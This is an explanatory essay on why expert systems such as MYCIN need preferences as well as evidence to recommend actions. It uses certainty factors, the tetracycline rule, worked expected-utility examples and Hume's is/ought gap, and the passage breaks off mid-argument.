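# Why expert systems cannot recommend actions from evidence alone

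## What does an expert system need in order to recommend an action?

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge to a particular case to reach a conclusion or recommend an action. People may have written the knowledge into the program as rules, or the program may have learned it from data. Much of the pioneering work was in medicine, where researchers in the 1980s pointed out that evidence alone is not enough to recommend a treatment. Evidence can show what is wrong with a patient and what would probably follow from each treatment, but the system also needs a preference among the possible results, and further tests do not supply one.

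Suppose two patients have the same bacterial infection and the same test results, and each can take either of two drugs. (The drugs and numbers are invented.) Drug A clears the infection promptly in everyone, but it leaves 5 patients in 100 with permanent partial hearing loss. Drug B never harms hearing, but it clears the infection promptly in only 85 patients in 100. The other 15 spend three more weeks in hospital before they recover. The first patient listens to music every evening and would accept a long hospital stay to protect that. The second hates hospitals and considers some hearing loss a nuisance that people live with. The first chooses B and the second chooses A, although they agree about all the chances and neither has made a mistake.

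Patients sometimes disagree because their circumstances differ, and a better-informed system could take those differences into account. A piano tuner who loses hearing may also lose a livelihood, and a system that knows the patient's trade can list that consequence. But two patients with the same trade, income and family could still disagree about whether three weeks in hospital is worse than a 1 in 20 chance of hearing loss. Listing more consequences may not settle the disagreement, because the patients may weigh those differently too.

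### MYCIN and its rules

MYCIN is the standard example of an early expert system. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began developing it in the early 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the project's own history, defines an expert system as one designed to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems, to reason in a way people can understand, and to be flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily. MYCIN's two main parts were a knowledge base, which held knowledge about infections, mostly as if-then rules, and an inference engine, which chained the rules together.

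From the start, the group wanted the system to advise on treatment as well as diagnosis. Stanley Cohen, the project's clinical pharmacologist, held strongly that a computer aid for medical decisions should suggest therapy. The chapter also cites evidence that such advice was needed. In a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients on antimicrobial drugs and judged 13% of the treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational.

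A typical MYCIN rule is roughly this: if the organism is gram-positive (the result of a standard staining test), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. The original program had about 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. It worked backwards from a goal. To find out whether a patient needed treatment, it looked for rules that could establish this, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules. It prompted the physician when it had no more rules to try or when the item was a laboratory result the physician might already know.

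The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number from -1 to 1 for how far evidence confirms or disconfirms a conclusion. At 1 the conclusion is definite, at -1 the evidence has effectively disproved it, and at 0 there is either no evidence or equal evidence for and against. In Shortliffe's example in *Details of the Consultation System*, one rule has three conditions (gram-negative, rod-shaped, aerobic) and a strength of 0.8 for the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The conditions have certainty factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The program takes the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty that all three hold, and multiplies it by the rule's strength to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, the program adds the two values and subtracts their product: 0.48 + 0.50 - 0.24 = 0.74.

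It is easy to read 0.74 as a 74% chance, but that would be wrong. MYCIN's designers had physicians enter their own certainty as a whole number from -10 to 10, partly to discourage comparison with probabilities. Shortliffe describes the certainty factor as a degree of belief. A later analysis by Heckerman (1992), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, treats it as a *change* in belief, and gives a formula that connects the two. For positive values,

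$$CF = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the conclusion. A certainty factor of 0.8 therefore means that the odds go up fivefold. If the organism had a 50% chance of being present beforehand, it now has a chance of about 83%. If it had a 1% chance beforehand, it now has a chance of a little under 5%. The certainty factor is the same in both cases, though a doctor might well treat one patient and not the other.

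A system that gives advice needs the probabilities themselves to weigh a treatment. In a foreword to Heckerman (1991), *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Shortliffe recalls that researchers in the early 1970s considered probability theory but tended to abandon it. It seemed to require unrealistic assumptions that pieces of evidence were independent, large tables of numbers that were hard to obtain and update, and heavy computation. The certainty factors used instead turned out to require independence assumptions of their own. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports of the same disaster, where certainty factors add up in the same way whether the reports are independent or all come from one source. Replacing certainty factors with proper probabilities would be a real improvement, but only to the part of the system that deals with evidence.

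### From the organism to the drug

MYCIN's task had four stages: decide which organisms, if any, are causing significant disease; determine their likely identity; decide which drugs are potentially useful; and select the best drug or drugs. One rule at the top of the program, the goal rule, covered the whole sequence. Shortliffe remarks that this rule, unlike the others, "does not lead to a conclusion" but "instead instigates actions". He is making a technical point about what the program does when the rule applies, but his distinction is similar to the one between evidential claims and recommendations. An *evidential claim* is a statement about what is, was or will be the case, which observation can support or undermine, such as the claim that an organism is a streptococcus. A judgement about which drug is best for a patient depends on evidential claims, but also on something else.

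MYCIN needed more than evidence to choose a drug for *Pseudomonas*, a common cause of hospital infections. It held figures from Stanford's microbiology laboratory for the proportion of *Pseudomonas* samples that each drug acted against. The figure was 0.96 for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, and 0.65 for the next drug, carbenicillin. The program treated drugs within 0.05 of each other as nearly equal on this measure, so the first three tied. It broke the tie using a scale from 1 to 10 on which the project's medical experts had ranked the drugs' relative efficacy. Gentamicin ranked highest of the three.

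According to Shortliffe, a drug's "efficacy" number reflected such factors as whether the drug kills bacteria or only stops their growth, and how likely it is to cause allergic sensitization. Each of these is a fact that could be investigated separately. Deciding how much extra risk of allergy to accept for a drug that kills the bacteria outright requires a *value judgment*, a judgment that one outcome is better than another, or by how much. The experts' scale combined the facts and the value judgment in one number, which was the same for every patient.

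Other parts of the procedure contained similar mixtures. The program tried to keep the number of drugs small, and it did not insist on changing a drug the physician had already started if it might work. One group of rules screened out unsuitable drugs. It included a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, which *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1986) later analysed. Because heavy use of a drug encourages resistant bacteria, another rule reserved gentamicin for a few kinds of organism, unless the patient was too sick to risk a different drug while waiting for laboratory results. This rule weighed the current patient's interests against those of future patients. Shortliffe called the method for picking the first-choice drug "somewhat arbitrary" and said it was under revision.

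The advice can still be good. Experienced specialists make such trade-offs every day, and the program copied theirs. Heckerman describes traditional expert systems in general as mimicking experts' recommendations. A program that copies a recommendation also copies the preferences behind it, even if nobody has written them down.

### The decision basis

Ronald Howard and James Matheson, two of the founders of decision analysis (applying decision theory to real choices), called the three ingredients of a decision the *decision basis*.

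- Alternatives: what could the person do?
- Information: what is the case, and what would probably follow from each alternative?
- Preferences: which of the possible results would the person rather have, and how strongly?

In MYCIN, the alternatives were the drugs on the compiled list, and the information was in the diagnostic rules and the laboratory figures. Preferences were not represented separately, which was typical of the period. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, observe that traditional AI research had paid little attention to human preferences and attitudes to risk, and that real applications had shown how much these mattered. Decision analysts had meanwhile developed the influence diagram, a graph with separate kinds of node for actions, uncertain facts and values.

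Combining the three parts requires a few more definitions. An *outcome* is a possible consequence of an action, described in every respect that matters to the person. In the two-drug example, "cured" is not an outcome, because it matters to the patient whether they are cured with their hearing intact or damaged. An outcome's *probability given the action* is the chance that it occurs if the person takes that action. The chance of three more weeks in hospital is 0.15 given drug B and zero given drug A. This is not the same as the chance that the patient has the infection, though one usually needs that chance to calculate the probability of an outcome.

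A *preference* is someone's ranking of outcomes, or of uncertain prospects of outcomes. A bare ranking is often too little to decide with. Both patients might put prompt recovery first, three weeks in hospital second and hearing loss last, and still choose different drugs, because they differ over how much worse the last is than the second. *Utility* captures this. It is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome, on a scale that allows averaging over chances. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

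$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Give prompt recovery with hearing intact a utility of 100 and recovery with hearing loss a utility of 0. The first patient puts three more weeks in hospital, followed by full recovery, at 90. Then:

$$EU(A) = 0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 0 = 95$$
$$EU(B) = 0.85 \times 100 + 0.15 \times 90 = 98.5$$

Drug B has the higher expected utility for the first patient. The second patient assigns the three weeks a utility of 50, which lowers drug B's expected utility to 92.5 and leaves drug A's at 95, so drug A now has the higher expected utility. The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ in only one utility.

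The first patient's 90 means that this patient would be indifferent between three more weeks in hospital for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of prompt recovery and a 10% chance of hearing loss. The second patient would be indifferent if the chances were 50-50. The end points of 100 and 0 are chosen for convenience, so using the same ones for both patients does not imply that hearing loss would hurt them equally.

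Decision theory, as Heckerman sets it out, combines the rules of probability with a principle of choice: take the action with the highest expected utility. Henrion and colleagues claim only that many, though not all, of those who examine the axioms underlying this principle find them compelling. The difference between the two patients' choices does not depend on the principle, since they had already chosen before anyone wrote down a utility. The formula keeps probabilities separate from utilities, so one can ask where each number came from. Henrion and colleagues similarly write that decision analysis replaces one hard judgment about which action is best with simpler ones about chances and preferences, without trying to remove subjective judgment.

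### Reports, predictions and recommendations

An expert system can print three kinds of statement that look alike. "The chance of infection is 0.7" is a report on the patient's condition. "This drug would cure 85 in 100" is a prediction of an action's effect. "Give this drug" is a recommendation that a person should take one action rather than the alternatives.

Reports and predictions are both evidential claims. If a system gives many patients a 0.7 chance of infection and only 4 in 10 turn out to be infected, the system is wrong and its builders can correct it. The same is true if the system predicts that a drug will cure 85 patients in 100 and it cures 60. A bad enough prediction will discredit a recommendation that rests on it. But a recommendation can also go wrong when every report and prediction behind it is correct, as it would if a system recommended drug A to the patient who loves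 music. Only recommendations are in dispute here. A system does not need a preference among outcomes to state their chances.

A diagnostic system recommends an action when it suggests a test, such as a biopsy, just as it does when it suggests a drug. Henrion and colleagues divide the work of such a system into diagnosis, choosing what further information to get, and treatment. Choosing a test means weighing the benefit of a possibly more accurate diagnosis against the expense of the test and any pain or risk to the patient.

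A rule's wording does not always show whether it describes evidence or gives a reason to act. MYCIN's rule for *Pseudomonas* has the form "I recommend therapy chosen from among the following drugs", with a number beside each drug. The numbers are laboratory proportions, such as 0.96 for gentamicin, that describe what happens to bacteria in a dish at one hospital. Such a proportion is not a prediction about a patient, let alone a reason to choose between two drugs with the same number.

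At the end of a consultation, MYCIN printed a "preferred therapy recommendation", such as penicillin combined with gentamicin, with doses. A physician who disliked it could request a second choice, and then a third. Each time, the program repeated its selection procedure without the earlier drugs, using the same built-in ranking and rules. Shortliffe's examples of the patient attributes MYCIN could record are name, sex, age, allergies and diagnoses, none of which is a preference.

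## Where is the value judgment in MYCIN's tetracycline rule?

One of MYCIN's rules for screening out unsuitable drugs treats an age under 8 as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that tetracycline, a common antibiotic, is not appropriate for the patient. Age is the only condition, and the conclusion is in effect an instruction to the doctor. In the 1980s this rule became the test case in an argument about what an expert system leaves out when it goes straight from evidence to advice. It suits the purpose because it is short and hardly anyone would object to it.

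MYCIN did not contain the reasons for the tetracycline rule. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes discovering this while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. A user could type "why" when MYCIN asked a question, but the program only printed the rule that used the information. If a doctor wanted to know why it mattered whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences), MYCIN printed a rule about whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Typing "why" again printed the rule that used that conclusion, and so on up to the rule about the organism. MYCIN could not explain to a student why any of these rules was correct. Clancey found that physicians, too, very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were right, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively.

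### From bone chemistry to an instruction

For tetracycline, Clancey wrote out the missing reasons as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bone → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

Every step in the chain up to the discoloured teeth is an evidential claim. A chemist can check whether the drug binds in growing bone, and a dentist can count how many of the children who took it have stained teeth. If hardly any do, that step is wrong.

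The step from "the teeth discolour" to "an undesirable change" is different because it adds a value judgment to a fact. A dentist can measure how dark the stain is and how long it lasts, but no measurement of the tooth shows that the stain is bad, or how bad.

To get from "an undesirable change" to "do not give tetracycline", someone must also judge that the stain is bad enough to outweigh whatever tetracycline does better than the alternatives. Clancey's diagram of undesirable changes also includes nausea, diarrhoea and photosensitivity (an excessive reaction of the skin to light). If any undesirable change were enough to rule out a drug, MYCIN could hardly have prescribed anything.

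Clancey calls the chain's level of detail arbitrary and points out that it omits how the binding occurs and which molecules or ions take part. A full explanation, he says, "quickly gets into chemical bonding theory". He thinks an explanation satisfies people once it connects with a pattern they already know, here that one avoids drugs with undesirable effects. People are content to stop there, "just as we don't feel compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth".

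This is surely right as a remark about teaching, but why people don't want black teeth is a separate question from how much they would give up to avoid them. Nearly everyone agrees that staining is undesirable, which establishes that it counts against the drug but not how heavily it counts compared with a greater chance of a cure. A student who has learned Clancey's chain can explain why doctors avoid tetracycline in young children without knowing when to give it anyway.

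Clancey compares the chain with one for a diagnostic rule. If a patient's white blood cell count is below 2.5 (in the units the rule uses), the bacteria *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* are possible causes of the infection. A count this low is leukopenia, a shortage of white cells. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three. Clancey calls explaining the rule this way "directly analogous" to pointing out that discoloured teeth are an undesirable body change.

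Both explanations put something particular under a familiar heading, so the analogy holds that far. But whether a person with few white cells is immunosuppressed depends on how their body responds to infection, which doctors can investigate. That chain ends with a claim about which bacteria are likely, and a laboratory culture can count against it. Laboratory work can also undermine the tetracycline chain by showing that the drug does not bind or that the teeth do not stain. But if it confirms the binding and the staining, two people who accept these results can still disagree about whether to give the drug.

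Clancey sorts the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds, none of which is a preference: identifying properties of a class, causes, commonsense facts about the world, and definitions within medicine. He treats the tetracycline rule as causal, although he also writes that the link in a rule can contain "cost/benefit judgments". *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a report version of the same work, holds that associations between data and hypotheses "can only be supported by appealing to" deeper knowledge of disease. That is plausible for the white-cell rule, but in the tetracycline rule, knowledge of the disease and the drug shows only that the drug stains teeth, not that doctors should avoid prescribing it for that reason.

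He also says that experts leave out steps such as the binding of the drug and its "social ramifications" (his phrase for the blackened permanent teeth) because these generally stay the same from one problem to the next. This explanation fits the binding, since the chemistry is much the same in every child, but it fits the social ramifications less well. Families differ in how much they mind stained teeth, and the same family may mind them much less when the infection is dangerous.

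### Can a longer chain close the gap?

Langlotz and two colleagues, including MYCIN's designer, Shortliffe, criticized the rule in 1986 as an example of a situation-action heuristic, a rule of thumb that goes directly from a description of a case to what to do. Jeffrey Bradshaw and John Boose, who were developing a tool called Aquinas for drawing knowledge out of experts, restated the argument in a 1987 workshop paper and a July 1988 manuscript. They argued that however finely Clancey's chain is divided, one link still goes from a situation to an action.

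Adding more facts to the explanation of the rule does not remove the need for a value judgment. More chemistry, such as which ions the drug binds to, how the bound drug colours the tooth, and how long the colour lasts, only adds steps before the stain. One could also add steps after the stain. For example, other children tease a child with dark teeth, and teasing makes the child unhappy, so the drug would make the child unhappy. These are also facts, if true, and a doctor might want to know them. But someone still has to get from "the drug would make the child unhappy" to "do not give the drug", which is the same kind of step as getting from "the drug would stain the child's teeth" to "do not give the drug".

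A more promising idea is to add the missing link as a rule: if a treatment causes an undesirable change and a better treatment is available, do not give it. With this rule, every step follows logically and the gap seems closed. But the program now has to establish that another treatment is better. Tests can show that the other drug cures fewer children and stains no teeth, but they can't settle whether that makes it better, which is the question the family and the doctor had to answer in the first place.

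These attempts show that detail is the wrong thing to add, though not that every possible chain must fail in the same way. Showing that would take a general argument of the kind philosophers have long debated. Langlotz and colleagues used decision theory to evaluate the rule, with calculations and plots from an automated decision-making tool. They suggested that combining decision theory with artificial intelligence would make expert systems better at justifying their decisions. This kind of justification compares giving tetracycline with doing something else, instead of lengthening the chain.

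### What does the .8 measure?

The rule's wording makes the missing comparison hard to see. The phrase "strongly suggestive evidence" makes the .8 look like the same sort of number as the 0.7 in MYCIN's streptococcus rule. In that rule the evidence bears on a definite question, whether the organism is a streptococcus. It is less clear what a patient's age is evidence of in the tetracycline rule. A child's being 6 is good evidence that tetracycline could stain the child's permanent teeth, but it is not in the same sense evidence that the drug is inappropriate, because whether the drug is appropriate is not a further fact about the child that a test might discover.

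The factor of .8 is also less than certainty, probably in part because stained teeth, though bad, were not judged bad enough to rule out the drug in all circumstances. More evidence about this patient's teeth would not remove that part of the gap, though it could remove any part that reflects doubt.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the MYCIN project's history, confirms that most of the program's certainty factors combined probabilities with costs and benefits. A few were purely statistical, such as those relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, which came from published studies of how common each cause is. The chapter also cites the criticism that considerations of utility were "buried" in the numbers. Clancey makes the same point about the causal rules, where a certainty factor reflects both the strength of an association and how important it is to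 consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

The chapter's example is a rule that suggests treating for *Pseudomonas* in a patient with burns. The rule leaves out several other organisms that can infect burns. It gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight because the organism is aggressive, often kills, and resists most common antibiotics. This makes sense for choosing a drug. But suppose, for illustration, that *Pseudomonas* causes 15 in 100 of these infections and a milder organism causes 40 in 100. A doctor who reads MYCIN's output as a list of likely causes will think *Pseudomonas* is much more common than it is. Worse, an engineer might check that weight against laboratory records, find it too high, and lower it. The diagnosis would then be more accurate, but the next patient with *Pseudomonas* might not get a drug that works against it.

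Two paediatricians could both settle on .8 for the tetracycline rule for different reasons. One believes that the drug stains the teeth of 9 children in 10 and considers this a moderate nuisance. The other believes that it stains the teeth of 3 in 10 and considers this a disfigurement for life. If a new study finds that the true figure is 3 in 10, the first should lower the .8 considerably, while the second has no reason to change it. An engineer who has only the .8 cannot tell which paediatrician wrote the rule, and so cannot tell whether the study should change it.

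Certainty factors could also reflect a third thing, the rule author's doubt about the rule itself. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that a factor of 0.2 might mean a fairly precise 20% increase in probability, or it might mean that the author was only 20% sure that any association existed. The chapter's count of the values in MYCIN's rules shows that they cluster at 0.8 and 0.2, leaving aside rules that reach their conclusions with certainty. Since 0.8 was one of the two values experts chose most often, it would be unwise to treat the 0.8 in the tetracycline rule as a careful measurement.

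MYCIN's designers had an answer to complaints like these. Patrick Suppes, a professor who advised on Shortliffe's thesis, had pressed them early on to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians do think or how they ought to think. They replied that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions, comparable to those of experts and intelligible to doctors. A number that mixes evidence with a value judgment can serve that purpose well as long as the circumstances its author had in mind still hold.

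### When the case changes

Bradshaw and Boose tested the rule by changing the circumstances. They supposed that the organism was resistant to the other drugs, that the side effect was milder than stained teeth, or that tetracycline stained the teeth of only 1 child in 100. A sensible doctor would at least reconsider in each case, but the rule still applies with a factor of .8 because the child is still under 8.

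A small calculation shows what the doctor would be thinking about. (All the numbers are invented.) Tetracycline cures 95 children in 100, and 30% of the children it cures have stained teeth afterwards. The alternative drug cures 85 in 100 and never stains. Give a failed treatment a utility of 0 and a cure with clean teeth a utility of 1. A cure with stained teeth has a utility of $1 - s$, where $s$ is the amount that the staining takes away. Then:

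$$EU(\text{tetracycline}) = 0.95 \times [0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times (1 - s)] = 0.95 - 0.285s$$
$$EU(\text{alternative}) = 0.85$$

Tetracycline has the higher expected utility when $0.285s$ is less than 0.10, or when $s$ is below about 0.35. Parents whose $s$ is 0.2 should choose tetracycline (0.893 against 0.85), and parents whose $s$ is 0.5 should choose the alternative (0.85 against 0.8075). MYCIN's rule would give both families the same advice, which would be wrong for the first family.

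Parents whose $s$ is exactly 0.35 would be indifferent between a certain cure with stained teeth and a gamble with a 65% chance of a cure with clean teeth and a 35% chance that the treatment fails. Whether parents would accept this gamble depends on what failure involves. If it means another week of fever and then a different drug, some parents would accept even worse odds to protect their child's permanent teeth, so their $s$ is above 0.35. If the child may die, almost no parents would accept the gamble, and $s$ is close to zero. The child's teeth and the chance of staining them are the same in both cases.

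Bradshaw and Boose's questions can be put to the same calculation.

| Change to the case | Tetracycline | Alternative | Tetracycline is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.95 - 0.285s$ | 0.85 | $s$ is below about 0.35 |
| The organism resists the alternative, which now cures only 40 in 100 | $0.95 - 0.285s$ | 0.40 | always, for any $s$ up to 1 |
| Tetracycline stains the teeth of 1 in 100 of those it cures | $0.95 - 0.0095s$ | 0.85 | always, for any $s$ up to 1 |
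| The side effect is milder, so that a family's $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | rises from 0.8075 to 0.9215 | 0.85 | it was worse and is now better |

An $s$ of 1 means that the parents consider a cure with stained teeth no better than no cure. Even these parents should choose tetracycline if it stains the teeth of only 1 patient in 100, since its expected utility is then 0.9405. So in some cases the recommendation is the same for almost any preference. But one learns this by including the preference in the comparison. MYCIN's rule uses only the patient's age, which is not enough to identify these cases.

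Resistance and rarer staining change separate probabilities in the calculation, and a milder side effect changes a utility. In MYCIN's rule, all three would have to change the .8, and the rule doesn't specify by how much.

There is a case for using a single number. If $q$ is the chance of staining among the children tetracycline cures, the drug's expected utility is $0.95 \times (1 - qs)$, so only the product of $q$ and $s$ matters. A 90% chance of a side effect with an $s$ of 0.1 has the same product, 0.09, as a 10% chance of one with an $s$ of 0.9. Tetracycline is the better drug in both cases, because the product is below about 0.105. Storing only the product would lose nothing for this one decision. Combining likelihood with importance is therefore not a mistake in itself, and any recommendation has to do it somewhere.

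But the product is a measure of expected harm, and MYCIN would have processed it as evidence. Suppose a second rule warned against tetracycline because it causes nausea, with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN's formula for combining factors would give $0.8 + 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.9$. That is reasonable for two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, because new evidence can add less when one is already close to certain. Harms don't generally work like this. The formula adds only 0.1 for the nausea instead of 0.5, but a child whose teeth will also stain doesn't find nausea four-fifths less unpleasant. The limit of 0.105 is also specific to this pair of drugs. If the alternative cured 75 in 100 instead of 85, the limit would be about 0.21.

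### Adding exceptions to the rule

An engineer could try to repair the rule by adding conditions, so that it applies only when the patient is under 8, the organism does not resist the other drugs, the staining is not rare, and the infection is not dangerous. This is the usual remedy when a rule produces bad advice in an unusual case. The three added yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and the engineer has to decide what the program should recommend in each. Five added conditions would have 32 combinations, all for one drug and one side effect.

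MYCIN's rule language complicated such repairs. The conditions at the top level of a rule had to be joined by "and", so, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the project encouraged rule writers to split "if A or B or C" into three rules, one for each condition. If all three conditions held, all three rules applied and their factors accumulated. Suppose a doctor considers tetracycline acceptable in a young child if the infection is dangerous, the staining is rare, or the other drugs have failed, and gives this a factor of .5. Three rules with a factor of .5 each would combine to give .875 for a child who meets all three conditions. The doctor might agree that this case is stronger, but never supplied that number. MYCIN also let rule writers put all three conditions into a single clause of one rule, which would give the same child a factor of .5, so the result depends on which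 form the writer chose.

However many rules the engineer is willing to write, they must still say what counts as "rare". With the original cure rates, parents whose $s$ is 0.5 should accept tetracycline if it stains fewer than about 21 in 100 of the children it cures. Parents whose $s$ is 1 should accept it only below about 10 or 11 in 100. If the alternative drug cured 75 in 100, the limit for the first parents would rise to about 42 in 100. Whether a drug meets a condition such as "staining affects fewer than 15 in 100" is a matter of fact, but the choice of 15 depends on how much someone minds the staining and on how good the other drugs are. The repair has moved the value judgment from the rule's conclusion into one of its conditions, where it is easier to mistake for evidence.

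The same may be true of the age cutoff of 8 in the original rule. Teeth do not stop developing on a child's eighth birthday, so the risk must already be shrinking before then and presumably continues for a while afterwards. Somebody had to decide at what age the remaining risk was small enough to ignore.

Henrion and colleagues write that decision analysts choose which details to include by asking whether each is likely to change the recommendation, which is a stricter test than whether it might be relevant. In the example, finding out whether tetracycline stains 1 child in 100 or 2 would be a waste of effort, because no family's choice depends on it. The difference between 15 and 25 in 100, however, could matter a great deal to a family whose $s$ is 0.5. An engineer can apply this test only to a model that already contains the preferences. With the rule alone, the engineer has no principled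 way to decide which new facts about tetracycline call for another condition.

Doctors can still rely on the original rule if other drugs cure nearly as many children, the staining is common and permanent, and families feel roughly the same way about it. Under those conditions, the rule gives the same answer as the calculation and takes far less work. But MYCIN had no record of the conditions, so it could not check whether they held for a particular child.

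## Can it be proved that evidence alone never settles what to do?

The gap in the tetracycline rule is an instance of a general result that has a short proof. When two actions differ in their likely outcomes, evidence about those outcomes never settles by itself which action to take. Suppose the evidence is as good as it could be, so that the system knows the exact probability of every outcome under each action and nobody disputes the figures.

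### Reversing the recommendation

Number the possible outcomes. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ given action A, and $q_i$ its probability given action B. Now give each outcome the utility $u_i = p_i - q_i$. The difference between the two expected utilities is

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,u_i = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

A sum of squares is never negative, and it is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. So if any outcome is more likely under one action than the other, A has the higher expected utility. If we then change the sign of every utility, the difference changes sign too, and B has the higher expected utility. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the same evidence is compatible with opposite recommendations.

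The two drugs from the beginning of the report can serve as the example.

| Outcome | Chance with drug A | Chance with drug B | $u = p - q$ | $-u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt recovery, hearing intact | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | -0.10 |
| Prompt recovery, hearing loss | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| Three more weeks in hospital, then full recovery | 0 | 0.15 | -0.15 | 0.15 |

With the utilities $u$, drug A scores $0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0975$ and drug B scores $0.85 \times 0.10 - 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.0625$. Drug A is ahead by 0.035, which is the sum of the three squares. With $-u$, the scores are -0.0975 and -0.0625, and drug B is ahead by the same amount.

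Somebody might obviously prefer either drug, but the formula also shows that both preferences are coherent. Decision theory requires a person's preferences to fit together, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Ranking options by expected utility meets that requirement whatever number is assigned to each outcome, so $-u$ meets it as well as $u$ does, and consistency does not determine which drug to choose.

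More evidence about the patient would not necessarily help either. Suppose a new test could predict exactly what each drug would do to this patient, and it showed that drug A would damage the patient's hearing and drug B would mean three more weeks in hospital. The patient would still have to choose between these outcomes, even with no uncertainty left. If the test showed instead that both drugs would cure the patient promptly and harmlessly, $p$ and $q$ would be identical and every utility would produce a tie. The evidence would then show that the choice makes no difference to these outcomes.

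With three or more actions, evidence can sometimes show that one of them is never uniquely best. If the hospital's third option is to toss a coin between the drugs, its expected utility is always halfway between those of A and B. Anyone who accepts expected utility can therefore see that the coin toss is never uniquely best, whatever the patient wants, but they still don't know whether to give A or B.

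### Can we rule out absurd preferences?

The proof assumes that any assignment of utilities is allowed. This looks like a weakness once we rescale the numbers in the table to run from 0 to 100. The utilities $u$ become 100 for prompt recovery with hearing intact, 80 for hearing loss and 0 for the hospital stay, which are plausible for a patient who hates hospitals. But $-u$ becomes 0, 20 and 100. A patient with those utilities would most like to spend three more weeks in hospital and least like to go home well. One could reasonably object that a medical system can ignore such patients.

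For these two drugs, ignoring them changes nothing. The patient who listens to music every evening gave the hospital stay a utility of 90 and hearing loss 0, and these ordinary values also favour drug B. The objection has more force when two drugs differ only in how well they work. Suppose drug C cures 95 patients in 100, drug D cures 60, and the rest die. Only someone who prefers death to a cure should choose D, and no doctor would wait for a patient's utilities before recommending C.

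The doctor is right to recommend C, but has used the premise that it is better to be cured than to die. A survey might show that 999 patients in 1,000 want to be cured. That is evidence about what patients want, but disregarding the remaining patient's preference requires someone to judge that it should not count. This value judgment is usually so uncontroversial that nobody notices making it, but occasionally it is wrong. A patient near the end of a painful illness may refuse treatment for pneumonia, and many doctors would respect that.

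Builders of expert systems can therefore leave out the patient's preferences in some cases without doing harm. Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, say that decision models built without the decision maker's preferences have "little general normative power". They make an exception when one option clearly dominates the others, meaning roughly that it is better on any preference the system needs to consider.

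They also argue that any system that recommends actions must contain a statement that takes it from a representation of the decision to a suggested action. They call this an *action axiom*, and they want it to be explicit so that the decision maker can approve or reject it. They favour "take the action with the highest expected utility", but a cautious person might prefer "take the action whose worst outcome is least bad". For the patient who gave the hospital stay 50 and hearing loss 0, the expected-utility rule selects drug A, but the cautious rule selects drug B, because its worst outcome is the hospital stay. The rules disagree even though the patient's utilities and the probabilities are the same, and no measurement of either drug shows which rule to use.

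### Duties and prohibitions

The proof also assumes that people judge actions only by their outcomes, but many people don't. They think, for example, that a doctor must not treat a competent adult who refuses treatment, even if the patient would be healthier for it. Someone who accepts this prohibition rules out the treatment because the patient refused it, without calculating how much the refusal is worth.

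An argument for a recommendation can use a prohibition in place of a utility, but a prohibition is not evidence either. Evidence can establish that the patient refused, that she understood the risks, and that the law forbids treating her. To conclude that the doctor should not treat her, one must also hold that refusal is decisive, or that doctors should obey the law in such cases. Two doctors could agree on all the facts, including what the law says, and still disagree about these further premises. A system that advises them must either assume one view or make its advice conditional on which view they hold.

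One could try to bring the prohibition into the original proof by describing outcomes more fully, so that "cured against her will" and "cured with her consent" are different outcomes, each with its own utility. This works for some duties, but a person who thinks the prohibition holds whatever the consequences may feel that any utility, however low, misdescribes it. The argument holds either way, because someone has to supply the doctor's objection, whether as a utility or as a rule.

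### "Is" and "ought"

The best-known statement of the gap between facts and duties comes from David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739. Hume complained that writers on morality suddenly move from what is the case to what ought to be. He called this change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning that it matters enormously, and wanted them to explain how they could deduce an "ought" from premises so unlike it. The same change occurs in Clancey's chain for tetracycline, between the stained teeth and the instruction not to give the drug.

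Philosophers use the name *Hume's Law* for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true. The law sounds obvious, but in its simple form it is false. Prior (1960), in *The Autonomy of Ethics*, produced counterexamples using nothing more exotic than the word "or". Pigden (2025), in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*, sets one of them out as a dilemma about this sentence:

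Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

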